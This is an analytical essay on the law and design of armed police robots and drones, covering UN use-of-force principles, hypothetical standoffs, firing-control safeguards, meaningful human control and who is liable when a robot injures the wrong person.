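The limits on firearms are tighter. Police may fire at a person to stop an "imminent threat of death or serious injury", or for a few closely related reasons, such as arresting someone who presents that danger. Even then, they may kill intentionally only when it is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". These provisions mention firearms but not explosives. It would be strange if police could avoid the strictest rule by using a bomb. Enemark applies the same high threshold to any weapon likely to kill.

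Before firing, officers must identify themselves and give "a clear warning of their intent to use firearms", early enough for the person to respond. A robot can give this warning through a loudspeaker, but the person has to understand that the machine belongs to the police, that it is armed, and what he should do to stop it from firing. The operator then has to see or hear whether the person obeys. If the connection is poor, a fair warning has to allow more time than one from an officer at the scene.

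The UN principles allow police to skip the warning if it would unduly endanger officers, risk death or serious harm to others, or clearly be inappropriate or pointless. When no officer is in danger, police cannot use the first exception. The second may still apply, for instance if a warning would give a gunman time to shoot a hostage.

Police must also make sure that injured people get "assistance and medical aid" at "the earliest possible moment". A robot is worst at meeting this duty, because although its camera can show medics where someone is bleeding and whether he still has a gun within reach, somebody has to go in to treat him. If police chose a robot because the room was too dangerous for officers, it may also be too dangerous for medics. Before firing, police would need a plan for reaching the injured person, and the longer reaching him would take, the stronger the case for using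 a less damaging weapon or none.

### Does remote force belong in policing?

In a 2014 report to the United Nations, Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings, raised a more basic objection. He questioned whether remotely controlled weapons should be considered lawful in policing as readily as in war. Police have a much stronger duty than soldiers to consider each person's circumstances and intentions before using force. He added that unmanned systems generally do not allow police to capture someone instead of using force. UN News' *Growing use of drones in law enforcement may violate human rights* quoted him as saying that such machines "can hardly do what police officers are supposed to do", such as helping people in need.

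The point about capture is strong when a machine works alone but weaker when officers are close by, as in Sacramento, where the drone took a man's knife and deputies arrested him. Heyns was writing about a whole class of machines, and many of his examples were drones and launchers used to control crowds or guard property, possibly with no officer ready to make an arrest.

Heyns also thought that many people would see force by machine as an affront to human dignity, and gave the example of using it against striking miners. This objection seems right for a crowd, where most people have threatened nobody. It is less convincing for a gunman who is killing people, because police would otherwise have to let him continue or shoot him some other way.

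His general argument about technology is the most useful one for police robots. If a machine gives police better ways to moderate and monitor force, he argued, they have a greater responsibility to use less of it and to account for what they do. An operator with a zoom camera, a loudspeaker and a negotiator on the line has less excuse for a bad choice than an officer with only a pistol and half a second to decide.

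Heyns warned that the label "less lethal" could lead police to skip this assessment. Even force that is unlikely to kill must be the minimum the situation requires. He wanted detailed rules and suggested, for example, that police should not use tear-gas grenades in closed spaces or Tasers on people standing on walls. The tear-gas rule would prevent many obvious uses of an armed ground robot, since police often send robots into rooms that officers do not want to enter. In Lubbock, police used a robot to spray tear gas into a barricaded room.

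Heyns's companion *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* called for a concerted effort to bring national laws on police use of force into line with international standards. The United Nations' *Guidance on less-lethal weapons in law enforcement* (2020) later covered particular weapons in more detail, with a focus on crowds. Under the rule Enemark quotes from it, governments should authorise remotely controlled less-lethal weapons only if they can ensure that their ordinary use would comply with human rights law. He objects that the guidance does not explain how police could do this. The rule is still useful because it puts the burden of showing compliance on police before they deploy the weapon, and a successful demonstration on a mannequin would not be enough.

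### Which police rules should apply to robots?

Isaacs and colleagues offer a way to decide which existing rules should carry over to robots. Some rules, such as the requirement to get a warrant before searching a home, constrain police. These exist because of the harm police can do, and an unjustified search is just as harmful when a robot carries it out. Other rules empower police, often because officers are in danger and have to decide quickly. That reason is much weaker when the officer is somewhere else.

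Their clearest example is the frisk, a quick search of someone's outer clothing. To protect themselves from hidden weapons, American police may frisk a person they have stopped. A robot does not need that protection, so the authors propose asking whether the public wants robots to do a job at all, whether robots need the same latitude as officers, and whether the harm that a rule was meant to prevent is still present.

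Rules on deadly force are difficult to sort this way because they both permit and forbid. Under *Garner*, police may shoot a dangerous burglar but not a harmless one. Isaacs and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of rule often come together, but another of their examples suggests how to separate them. After an arrest in a home, police may check the rooms for anyone hiding there, partly for their own safety and partly for that of others. For robots, Isaacs and colleagues suggest allowing the check only if police have reason to believe someone else is there.

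Applying the same approach to force would keep the ban on shooting people who threaten nobody and the permission to use force to protect others. It would remove the permission for officers to use force to protect themselves. It would keep the allowance for quick decisions only when a threat to another person left the operator no time.

Isaacs and colleagues go further, arguing that the standards for robots must be "far more stringent" than those for officers. They want strong duties to de-escalate, and suggest that lawmakers might allow robotic force only when it replaces lethal force with something less lethal. That limit would fit substitution, the best argument for these machines. It would also have ruled out the bomb in Dallas, and would stop police from using a robot to shoot and kill a man who was killing hostages, even if they had no other way to stop him in time.

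A stricter standard for robots might also encourage commanders to put officers in danger. If a robot's operator has to wait but an officer in the room may shoot in self-defence, a commander who wants to end the incident quickly could send in officers. The danger they faced would then help to justify the shooting. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring commanders to justify sending in either officers or robots. American courts could also discourage it if they decided that a shooting is harder to justify when police created the danger themselves.

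### The tele-present officer

Enemark calls an officer who sees and acts through a drone "tele-present". He judges such an officer by the principles of necessity, proportionality and precaution. Precaution means planning an operation so that death and injury are less likely. A commander can breach this principle hours before anyone fires, for example by sending home officers who might have been needed to make an arrest.

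His case in favour starts from the United Nations principles, which recommend shields, helmets and bulletproof vehicles so that police have less need to use weapons. A drone could protect officers in a similar way. He notes that police in Northern Ireland used force much less after they received body-length shields and fireproof overalls. The drone's operator also has no reason to shoot in self-defence at someone who reaches suddenly for what turns out to be a phone.

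The comparison with Northern Ireland supports protecting officers, but not necessarily moving them away. An officer behind a shield can still talk to someone, take him by the arm and handcuff him. Enemark recognises this difference. Most police force consists of pushing and holding, which an armed drone cannot do. Its mildest weapons may be a Taser, rubber bullets or irritant spray, so police may be tempted to use more force than they need.

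That objection applies most clearly when a drone replaces every officer at the scene. If officers are waiting outside, the operator can leave the milder force to them. The problem is more serious for a school drone that arrives minutes before police, or an explosive drone over a district that police cannot enter.

Enemark thinks sending an armed drone would probably be necessary and proportionate if a lone sniper in a tall building were firing into a crowd and no bystanders were near him. He is much more doubtful about using one against a suspected suicide bomber in a crowd. An officer there could study the person's behaviour, approach less conspicuously than a drone, and fire from very close range if there was no other way. He argues that officers need to be present in such cases and accept the risk.

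He expects weapons on drones to make violence in crowds worse. Tear gas can cause a stampede however police deliver it, and people may become angrier when the officers using force are out of sight and out of reach. The crowd may also doubt that force is needed when there are no officers on the ground to protect. He cites no test of how crowds react to armed drones, so this is a reasonable prediction rather than an established effect.

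### People who are still in danger

Supporters of armed robots can answer both arguments by pointing out that other people may be in danger even when the operator is safe, such as hostages in the room, neighbours behind a thin wall or officers holding the cordon. This is a good reply to the view that a robot should never use force because it has no life of its own to defend. But Isaacs and colleagues already accept that a robot might one day save many lives, and Enemark expects the need to defend others to put operators under pressure to act quickly.

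The law should not treat all these people the same way. A hostage cannot leave, and a neighbour may not know there is any danger. Officers at the cordon can often move behind better cover. The threat to them does not make force necessary if they can move without letting a gunman escape or leaving somebody else exposed, but it may make force necessary if they have to stay where they are because a school is behind them.

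A police chief may argue that using a robot's weapon is necessary because the only alternative is to send in a team of officers, some of whom will die. That would be a strong argument if someone had to go in immediately. Otherwise, the danger comes from a plan that police do not have to carry out. Counting that danger as an imminent threat would justify killing almost anyone who had a gun and refused to come out.

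### A gunman firing only at the robot

Suppose a man is alone in a house. Police have evacuated the neighbours, and every officer is behind cover that the man's bullets cannot get through. A robot comes through the front door, and he shoots at it.

Isaacs and colleagues write that this "hardly justifies" force against him, and deadly force would fail all three tests. He poses no imminent threat to a person. Force is unnecessary because the operator can back the robot out. It is also disproportionate because police would be killing a man to save a machine, even if the robot were as expensive as Seattle's.

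The shots are still evidence that he is armed and willing to fire, and he may have thought an officer was behind the robot. If he later ran towards the cordon with the gun, a court applying *Barnes* could take the earlier shots into account. Police may also arrest him for the shooting, and under *Graham* his resistance could help justify milder force, such as irritant spray. Under the UN principles, they would first have to try talking or waiting, unless neither offered any promise of working.

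Now suppose police have overlooked a child in the next room. A bullet that misses the robot could go through the wall, so the child faces an imminent threat. But the robot is drawing the gunfire, and withdrawing it may protect the child sooner than shooting the man would. If police leave the robot there and then kill him to protect the child, they have helped create the danger they use to justify killing him.

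### A barricaded gunman with no hostages

In the second case, a man killed someone an hour ago and has shut himself in an office with a rifle. The building is otherwise empty and police cover every exit. He tells a negotiator that he will shoot anyone who comes in.

His threat is serious but conditional, and police control whether anyone comes in. Enemark, following Heyns, divides necessity into three parts. Police must have no less harmful means available, must use no more force than they need, and must need to act within "seconds, not hours". Unless something changes, police here have hours. Using a robot to kill the man would fail the tests of imminence and necessity.

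Proportionality is less clear, because he has already killed once and might do so again. The killing gives police reason to take his threats seriously and keep him contained, but it does not allow them to punish him, which is a court's job.

While police wait, officers get tired, people cannot go home, and the man may shoot himself or try to break out. If he starts firing through a window at people who cannot get away, or comes out shooting, the threat becomes imminent, and an operator whose robot is already in the corridor may be best placed to stop him. Police can prepare for such an attack without treating it as already under way.

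An American court might give police more latitude. The man is armed, his crime is extremely serious, and he is resisting arrest, so all three *Graham* factors could count against him. The case for force was stronger in Dallas because Micah Johnson had resumed shooting at officers. Whether killing him was strictly unavoidable depends partly on whether those officers could have moved out of his line of fire and still kept him contained. The main public accounts do not make clear whether they could.

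Gas or a stun grenade would be easier to justify than a bomb, but would not automatically be lawful. Police would first need to give negotiation a real chance, consider the size of the room, and place officers where they could arrest the suspect if he came out. The exceptions to the duty to warn will rarely apply in a long standoff, because a negotiator can tell him exactly what will happen, where to leave the rifle and which door to use, then give him time to do it.

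### A gunman shooting hostages

In the third case, a gunman is in a locked room with six hostages and has started to shoot them. The hostages face an imminent threat, so it does not matter that the operator is safe. Even the strictest reading of the UN principles allows police to kill the gunman if that is the only way to stop him. They can also skip the warning if it would give him time to shoot someone else.

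Necessity then depends on what else could stop him as quickly. An officer with a clear shot, or a team already at the door, may be faster and more reliable than a robot coming down the corridor. If hostages are dying, police should not hold that team back for its own safety. But if the team needs two minutes to break through a steel door and a small drone can get through a window in ten seconds, the drone may be necessary even though it is a worse weapon.

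Whether force is proportionate depends on its effects on the hostages as well as the gunman. An explosive charge like the one in Dallas could kill the hostages. A bullet may pass through the gunman and hit someone behind him. Enemark notes that firing from directly overhead may reduce that risk, but that the bullet could bounce off a hard floor. The hostages are also likely to be moving, and one could step in front of the gunman before the operator's command takes effect. Pepper gel is less likely to kill a hostage, but it could blind people trying to escape, and the gunman could still fire without being able to see.

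The gunman may also stop shooting just before the operator is ready. In *Barnes*, the U.S. Supreme Court discussed an earlier case in which police chased a driver for more than five minutes at speeds that sometimes exceeded 100 miles an hour. An officer shot him when his car had almost stopped, and the Court accepted the shooting because he was still trying to get away and would have endangered others again. By the same reasoning, a gunman who pauses to reload is still an imminent threat. He stops being one if he puts the gun on the floor and steps back, so the operator has to be able to see whether he has done that.

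The duty to provide medical aid covers the gunman as well as the hostages. Some hostages are already bleeding, so officers and medics have to be ready to enter as soon as the shooting stops, or sooner if the robot fails.

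## What must the control system guarantee before a weapon can fire?

When a gunman is killing hostages, the law may allow an operator to shoot him and no one else, and only until he puts down the gun. The control system partly determines whether the operator can stay within those limits. It consists of the screen and controls, the radio link, the software, the lock on the weapon and the rules about who may unlock it.

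The most detailed public requirements for such systems are military and don't bind police departments. The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers remotely operated armed machines as well as autonomous weapons, and its guidelines are meant to make unintended attacks rarer and less harmful. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the think tank CSIS. Military engineers also have a safety guide, the department's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021).

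A military safety briefing published by NDIA, a defence-industry association, lists "inadvertent firing" and "erroneous firing" among the hazards of armed unmanned machines. An inadvertent shot is presumably one that nobody meant to fire, and a good lock can prevent it. An erroneous shot is harder to prevent, because an operator who has misread the video will unlock the weapon in good faith.

### The firing sequence

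A remote use of force has eleven steps. In the table, "proposed" means that the main public accounts do not show the safeguard working on an armed police robot.

| Step | Likely failure | Safeguard | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the person | Operator mistakes a hostage or an officer for the suspect | Confirmation from someone at the scene | Informal practice with unarmed drones |
| Confirm the threat | A harmless object looks like a gun | Clear, current video and a second opinion | Shared video exists; a required second opinion is proposed |
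| Request authority | Commander gets an incomplete account | A set form of request, with live video | Proposed |
| Approve | Permission is vague or out of date | A named approver and a time limit | San Francisco named approvers in 2022; the time limit is proposed |
| Enable the weapon | The weapon is live too early | Supervisor's lockout | Proposed |
| Warn | The person cannot hear or understand | Two-way audio and time to respond | Two-way audio exists on unarmed police robots |
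| Check again | The person has surrendered since the approval | A fresh decision by the operator, who may refuse | British rule for firearms officers |
| Trigger | The command arrives late | A limit on delay | Proposed |
| Stop | The stop command never arrives | Abort command and a safe state after link loss | A weaker military rule exists for link loss |
| Give aid | Nobody can reach the injured person | Medics in place before firing | UN principles require prompt aid |
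| Preserve the record | Evidence is missing or altered | Automatic, tamper-evident log | New York police log unarmed use; tamper evidence is proposed |

Identifying the person and confirming the threat are separate steps because an operator can get one right and the other wrong. The operator may correctly identify a wanted man in a kitchen but mistake his phone for a gun, or correctly see a gun in a school corridor but not realize that the person holding it is an armed member of staff. An operator who has to say aloud who the person is, what he is doing and whom he is endangering may notice that one of the answers is a guess. Someone at the scene is especially useful for this check, because a second person watching the same poor video may make the same mistake as the operator.

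The operator also needs to know how old the picture is. A frozen image of a man holding a rifle looks just like live video of him standing still. A running clock on the video would help, and the system could keep the weapon locked whenever the picture stops updating.

### The supervisor's lockout

Isaacs and colleagues propose locking operators out of a robot's weapon until a supervisor has approved the use of force and certified that it complies with guidelines written for robots. Police in San Francisco and New York already had rules about permission, but an operator can break a written rule by accident or in a panic. A lockout would prevent the operator from firing without the supervisor's approval.

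The protection a second person adds depends on what that person knows. Suppose an operator would wrongly ask to fire in one in ten unclear incidents, and a supervisor would wrongly agree in one in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong in only one incident in 100. But if the supervisor knows only what the operator reports, most of the operator's mistakes will get through, and the rate will stay close to one in ten. The supervisor therefore needs the live video and, if possible, a separate line to the negotiator or to officers at the scene.

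An approval to fire should cover one person, one payload and a short period, after which the weapon locks again. Otherwise, an approval that a chief gave while a man was shooting could still be in force when the man walks out with his hands up. Like a British commander's authorisation, unlocking the weapon should also leave the operator free not to fire.

Requiring a supervisor's approval delays the shot, and the delay matters most when someone is killing hostages. A school drone is supposed to reach an attacker in 15 seconds. A supervisor who joined at the end would have to understand the scene almost instantly, and would probably approve whatever the pilot asked for. One who had been watching since the launch could decide faster and with better reason. If a department cannot provide such a supervisor around the clock, that is a good reason to leave the weapon off the machine but a poor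 reason to let the operator bypass the lock.

People can do some of the thinking in advance, when they are under less pressure. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, suggests that military commanders write an "advance control directive" for autonomous weapons, modeled on the document in which a patient decides what treatment to accept if they later cannot choose. Commanders would first work through the machine's decisions in simulation, with fast events slowed down so that they could consider each one.

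Police could use the rehearsals without letting a weapon fire whenever preset conditions are met. The College of Policing rejects preset firing conditions for human officers because circumstances change. Preset conditions are much safer when they only keep a weapon locked. A department could decide, for example, that its robots will never release gas in a small closed room. If that decision is wrong in a particular case, police have lost an option, but the machine has not hurt anyone by itself.

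### From the warning to the shot

Enabling the weapon before the warning lets the operator respond at once if the person reacts by attacking a hostage. But it also leaves the weapon live during the tensest part of the encounter, when a startled operator is most likely to press a control by accident. In a long standoff with nobody else in danger, the operator can give the warning first and ask for the weapon to be enabled later.

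The operator has to know that the warning was audible. On a robot with two-way audio, the microphone can pick up the robot's own loudspeaker, so the operator can hear whether a siren or a barking dog drowned out the words. After the warning, the operator has to look again and make a new decision, because the reason for the earlier approval no longer holds if the person has complied.

The system should measure the delays from camera to screen and from trigger to weapon, and lock the weapon if their total is too long. Nobody has established a safe limit for firing at a person. The experiments on steering are only a rough guide, because a tolerable delay for shooting depends on how fast people are moving and how close the nearest bystander is. Police would have to set a limit for each weapon and test it with moving people.

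### Stopping, and losing the link

Many more people should be able to stop a weapon than to fire it, because a mistaken shot cannot be undone and, in most standoffs, a mistaken stop causes a delay of only a few seconds. An officer at a window who sees the suspect drop his gun should be able to lock the weapon without first persuading the operator. If the gunman is still shooting, though, a mistaken stop could lead to a hostage's death, so officers would need to practise using the lock.

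An abort command also stops being useful after a certain point, which depends on the payload. An operator may be able to stop a stream of irritant halfway through, but cannot recall a projectile. The operator and supervisor should know where that point is before they enable the weapon.

If the link to the robot fails, the operator can no longer stop the weapon. The 2012 version of the Department of Defense directive required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned machine not choose new targets by itself when communications degrade or fail. That rule does not forbid the weapon from continuing to attack a target that a person has already selected. This may make sense for a missile on its way to an enemy ship, but it is too weak for policing, where the targeted person may surrender just after the link drops. A police weapon should lock when the link fails and stay locked after the link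 returns until the operator has looked at the scene again and the supervisor has renewed the approval.

Locking the weapon does not always make the machine safe. A ground robot can usually stop, but a drone that stops its motors will fall on whoever is below. NDIA's list of hazards includes unsafe returns to base, which would cover a drone that flies home with a live explosive. In Lubbock, where operators pinned a man under a robot, a robot that stopped when it lost its link would have stayed on top of him. Police need to choose a safe state for each machine and each task, and officers nearby need a way to move a robot that no longer responds.

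One documented safeguard is a cable, which bomb squads often use to keep control of their robots despite radio interference, as Popular Science reported. A cable limits the robot's range and can snag on furniture, and it is of little use to a drone flying down a school corridor. For a slow approach to a barricaded room, it may be worth these drawbacks.

### Aid and evidence

After a shot, the weapon has to lock before medics go in. Someone has to tell them it is locked, because they cannot see from the doorway whether the robot is safe to approach. The on-scene commander should also check that the robot is not blocking the only way in.

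Isaacs and colleagues suggest that operators could record the entire deployment and delete the video after a set period unless it relates to an investigation. They also want an independent and public review every time a robot uses force. The Policing Project's framework adds regular audits to check that departments follow their own rules, according to Governing.

For such a review, the system should save what the operator saw as well as the robot's video, because the picture on the operator's screen may have been delayed, blurrier or more cluttered than the camera's recording. A useful log would also include the quality of the link, any alerts from the software, and who gave each approval and command, and when. The log should be tamper-evident, meaning that any later change leaves a visible trace, and someone outside the department should hold a copy.

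### What makes human control meaningful?

A robot could have all these locks and logs and still fire without a meaningful human decision. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* criticises the common military requirement of an operator somewhere "in the kill chain" as too loose. Operators may have little time and incomplete information, and people tend to accept an automated system's output passively.

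*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two conditions for control that is more than a formality. It starts from a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their actions. On that theory, a person with a severe phobia may cause an action without really controlling it, because the phobia would produce the same action no matter what good reasons there were against it. The paper applies this idea to people and machines working together.

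They call their first condition *tracking*. The whole system, including its operators, must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts those reasons depend on, so that it would behave differently if those facts were different. They illustrate this with software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was really detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. A weapon detector that reacted to dark hallways instead of guns would have the same fault, and tests with real guns in dark hallways would not reveal it.

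The most important tracking test for a police robot is whether it would still fire if the suspect surrendered. In Dallas, the answer is uncertain, because the operator might not have seen Johnson put down his gun behind the wall.

The other condition, *tracing*, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. Responsibility can trace back to an earlier choice, as it does for a drunk driver who could not control the car when it crashed but had chosen to drink before driving.

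The Dallas case does better on the tracing condition. The chief accepted responsibility and asked about the size of the charge, although he had little time to learn how an improvised weapon might fail. Tracing fails when one person understands the weapon and another accepts responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will deal with them, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Knowledge and responsibility could easily be split in the same way between a drone maker and a police chief.

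A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack may be in full control of it and meet both of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions. Evidence of meaningful control therefore would not prove that the drone strikes in Haiti were lawful, though a lack of control would be a reason to stop them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also leave open whether a highly autonomous weapon could meet their conditions if people restricted its use carefully enough. Human control over police use of force has to be stricter, with a person deciding on each use, because police must judge what each individual is doing at that moment.

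Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out a difficulty with tracking. Reasons do not always favour a single action, even after someone has weighed them properly. Suppose a man is holding a knife to his own throat. Irritant spray might make him drop it, or might make him cut himself. If the reasons favour neither spraying nor waiting, no system can respond to them "correctly". Police could at least agree on a default beforehand, and waiting is usually the better one because it leaves both options open.

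Kozlovski also stresses that tracing requires more than naming a responsible person. That person needs suitable training, and the system must make it technically possible for them to act. A supervisor who holds the key to the lockout but follows the incident by telephone would be responsible in name, with little ability to act.

### Aiming aids and threat alerts

Software can help a person make a decision or replace that decision unnoticed. An aiming aid keeps a weapon pointed at whatever the operator has selected. The targeting software for Axon's proposed Taser drone was supposed to do this. A threat alert marks a person or an object as dangerous.

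Aiming aids steady the weapon, which makes it less likely to hit a bystander. But the operator chooses a person, while the software follows only a shape on the screen. If two people cross in a doorway, the software may start following the wrong one, and an operator watching the aiming mark instead of their faces may not notice. Whenever the system could have confused two people, it should drop its aim and ask the operator to select again. Under a similar rule in American military policy, an autonomous weapon should seek further human input or end an attack if it cannot complete the attack consistently with the operator's intentions, according to *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*.

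Threat alerts are more worrying because they affect the decision to fire, not just the aim. A red box marked "gun" around a man's hand primes the operator to see a gun before they have looked for themselves. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* quotes the US delegation to the international talks on autonomous weapons as acknowledging that an operator who only reflexively approves a weapon's recommendations exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force". Rick Smith's early idea for school drones, in which police would fire within two seconds of the first gunshot, would have left operators little time to do more than approve by reflex.

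As a safeguard, departments could have the operator record a judgment before the alert appears and then compare it with the alert, though this would be too slow in some emergencies. They could also include false alerts in training exercises and count how often operators reject them, because an operator who approves every false alert in training is unlikely to catch one in the field.

### Measuring the operator's contribution

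Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a way to measure how much a person adds to decisions shared with software. For a weapon with a single alert, their formula is:

**Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)**

Z is the outcome, such as fire or hold, and Y is the software's classification. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, which equals −Σ p log₂ p for outcomes with probabilities p. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome before anyone knows the classification, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The model attributes all the remaining uncertainty to the human. A score of 0 means that the software fully determines the outcome, and a score of 1 that the outcome is independent of the software.

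Suppose the software recommends firing in half of a large set of simulated incidents and holding fire in the other half. An operator who always follows it will also fire in half of them, so H(Z) is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss. But the outcome can be predicted perfectly from the alert, so H(Z | Y) and the score are both 0.

A second operator departs from the alert 10 per cent of the time, equally often in each direction. This operator still fires in half the incidents, so H(Z) is still 1, but the alert now predicts the outcome only 90 per cent of the time:

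H(Z | Y) = −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47

The score is 0.47 divided by 1, or 0.47, regardless of why the operator departed from the alert. To see what this means for the quality of decisions, suppose the alert is wrong in 10 per cent of the incidents, again equally often in each direction.

| Operator | Score | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the alert | 0 | 90% |
| Departs from it at random, 10 per cent of the time | 0.47 | 82% |
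| Departs from it only when it is wrong | 0.47 | 100% |
| Ignores it and tosses a coin | 1 | 50% |
| Always does the opposite | 0 | 10% |

The formula measures how unpredictable the outcome is once the alert is known, and careless choices are at least as unpredictable as careful ones. An operator who catches every mistake therefore gets the same score as one who departs from the alert at random, and one who tosses a coin gets the highest score. A low score in exercises is still a useful warning that the human approval may be adding nothing. But because a high score isn't evidence of good judgment, a department would also have to check whether operators make better decisions with the software than the software makes alone.

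Douer and Meyer's results show that an operator can get a low score even when relying on the software is the right choice. They modelled a perfectly rational operator who knows how good the software is. When the software was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from non-targets, the operator's score fell below 20 per cent, and when it was more than three times as good, the score was close to zero. A department that installs very accurate software and still describes the operator as the decision-maker may therefore be blaming that person for choices they hardly influence.

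In the model, it made no difference whether the operator had to press a button to approve an attack or to cancel one. But the model does not include time, and for a police robot the difference is large. If the link breaks or the operator is distracted, a weapon that needs approval does not fire, while one that fires unless someone cancels still does.

The model also requires stable probabilities estimated from many decisions. Its result is an average across those decisions, so it cannot measure how responsible an operator was for one particular shot. Police use force by robot so rarely that a department would have to estimate the probabilities from simulations, where operators may be more attentive because they know they are being tested.

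### Malfunctions and hacking

In February 2011 a woman found grenades while clearing out a garage in San Francisco, and police sent a bomb-disposal robot to remove them. *ROBOT COP scatters LIVE GRENADES in San Francisco STREET* (Page, 2011) reports that the robot scattered grenades across the street with its arm and then drove over them. None of them exploded. KQED's *Police Robot Removes Grenades From San Francisco Garage*, written that day, mentions the robot running over one grenade and quotes a police lieutenant who did not know whether the grenades were real.

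Page, a former military bomb-disposal operator, pointed out that a person was steering the robot, so it was a little unfair to blame the machine. He also said that such robots are harder to handle than they look, and that a British operator would probably not have used one for apparently unmodified old grenades. The accounts do not establish whether the cause was the operator's handling, a poor view or a faulty gripper. Any of these could also make a robot drop an explosive charge on its way to a suspect, and a trigger lock would not stop the charge from falling next to a hostage.

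Other failures have been worse, such as an accidental drone explosion that killed two Haitian police officers. Isaacs and colleagues note that, outside policing, drones have fallen on people's heads and hit cyclists. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the 2012 Pentagon directive listed human error, breakdowns in how people and machines interact, degraded communications, software mistakes and cyber attacks among the causes of unintended attacks.

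Isaacs and colleagues and Governing both warn that someone could hack a police robot, but neither gives an example of an outsider taking control of one. The lack of examples is only mildly reassuring, because there are still few armed police robots and departments publish little about their failures. Even without firing the weapon, an intruder could lead an operator to shoot someone who had surrendered, by blocking the video at the wrong moment or replacing it with older images. The system therefore has to verify who is sending each command and where each image comes from, and lock the weapon if it cannot do both.

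Isaacs and colleagues want manufacturers to be able to disable robots that a police department is misusing. This would give the public some protection against a reckless department, but it would also give anyone who broke into the manufacturer's network a way to reach every robot it had sold. The risk is smaller if the manufacturer's connection can only lock the weapon, not unlock it, aim it or steer the robot. Even then, an intruder could disable a robot while police were relying on it to save a hostage.

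The US Department of Defense says its policy requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to show suitable performance and reliability "under realistic conditions" before the military uses them. Isaacs and colleagues suggest that police robots may eventually need a licensing agency to test them before they go on sale. A realistic test would have to include failures as well as the mission. Testers could cut the link after the supervisor approves a shot, freeze the video, send a false alert, or have an actor drop his gun while the operator's thumb is on the trigger.

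## Who answers when a robot injures or kills the wrong person?

A tester who deliberately freezes a robot's video can stop the exercise before anyone gets hurt. In the following hypothetical case, the video freezes during a standoff.

A man with a knife has threatened people in an apartment building, and police have sent a ground robot with an electroshock device into his hallway. The operator is in a van outside. A supervisor at headquarters, watching the same video, sees the man in his doorway with the knife raised and approves one shot. Three seconds later the video freezes, but nothing on the screen indicates this. The man goes back inside, and a woman from the next apartment walks past his door towards the stairs. Six seconds after the freeze, the operator fires at the man in the frozen video. The darts hit the woman, who falls and suffers a lasting brain injury.

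| Who | Knew | Controlled | Owed the woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The man had a knife, but not that the picture was old | The trigger | A check that the video was live |
| Approving supervisor | Only what the same video showed | Permission to fire | A question about who else was in the hallway |
| On-scene commander | A resident was leaving her apartment, according to an officer's radio message | The cordon and the radio | An immediate warning to the operator |
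| Police chief | The video had frozen twice in training | Whether the robot went into service | A halt until someone fixed the fault |
| City | The chief had reported both freezes | Money, policy and training | A rule against firing on old video |
| Manufacturer | The video could freeze unnoticed, so it had issued an update that locked the weapon | The design | The lock from the start, and a clear warning to buyers |
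| Private contractor | The update was two months overdue | Maintenance | Installing it on time |

No one person knew both that the picture could be old and that a woman was in the hallway. The operator, who caused the harm most directly, knew the least about either fact.

### Criminal charges

American prosecutors sometimes charge police officers over deaths. *Robocops to the Rescue?* (Hamilton and Shackelford, 2025) gives the example of Sean Grayson, an Illinois deputy who shot Sonya Massey in her home in 2024 after she had called the police about a suspected prowler. A body camera recorded the encounter. Prosecutors charged Grayson with first-degree murder, and a jury convicted him of second-degree murder in 2025.

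The hypothetical operator is much less likely to be convicted of a crime. Serious charges generally require proof of what a person intended or which risks they chose to ignore, and the operator honestly thought the target was an armed man. A prosecutor would have a stronger case if the operator had noticed that the picture had frozen and fired anyway. The same applies to the supervisor. The contractor's late update was careless, but that kind of carelessness is rarely a crime.

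Even when police mean to kill, as in Dallas, a grand jury may decline to charge anyone. The woman would probably have to rely on a civil lawsuit.

### Suing the officers

A federal law, Section 1983, lets people sue state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights. The woman would argue that the shock was an unreasonable seizure under the Fourth Amendment, but she would first have to show that it was a seizure. In *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989), the Supreme Court wrote that a seizure has to be deliberate, although police can deliberately seize the wrong person. Her case is hard to classify because the operator meant to shock whoever was in the doorway, which resembles mistaken identity, but was aiming at an image of somebody who had left, which is a little like a stray shot. If a court treated it as a stray shot, she would probably have to meet a much harder test under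 a different part of the Constitution.

If she got past that obstacle, the court would ask whether a reasonable operator would have realised that the picture was old. Even if so, the operator could claim qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a right that was "clearly established" at the time. Isaacs and colleagues explain that courts created the doctrine to give officials room for reasonable mistakes about the law.

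The federal appeals court decision in *Baxter v. Bracey* (6th Cir. 2018) shows how small differences can defeat a claim. In January 2014, Alexander Baxter fled from a burglary in Nashville and hid in a basement. Two officers warned him twice that they would release a dog, but he stayed silent. The dog found him, and he said he then raised his hands. Within five to ten seconds, one officer released the dog again and it bit him under the arm.

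Baxter relied on an earlier case in which the same court ruled against police for using a dog on two people who were not running away. But in that case the dog was poorly trained and the police gave no warning. The dog that bit Baxter was well trained, and he had fled, hidden and ignored the warnings. The court thought his raised hands might have shown that he was no threat, but he could not cite a case holding that raised hands alone made the bite unlawful, so the court gave both officers immunity.

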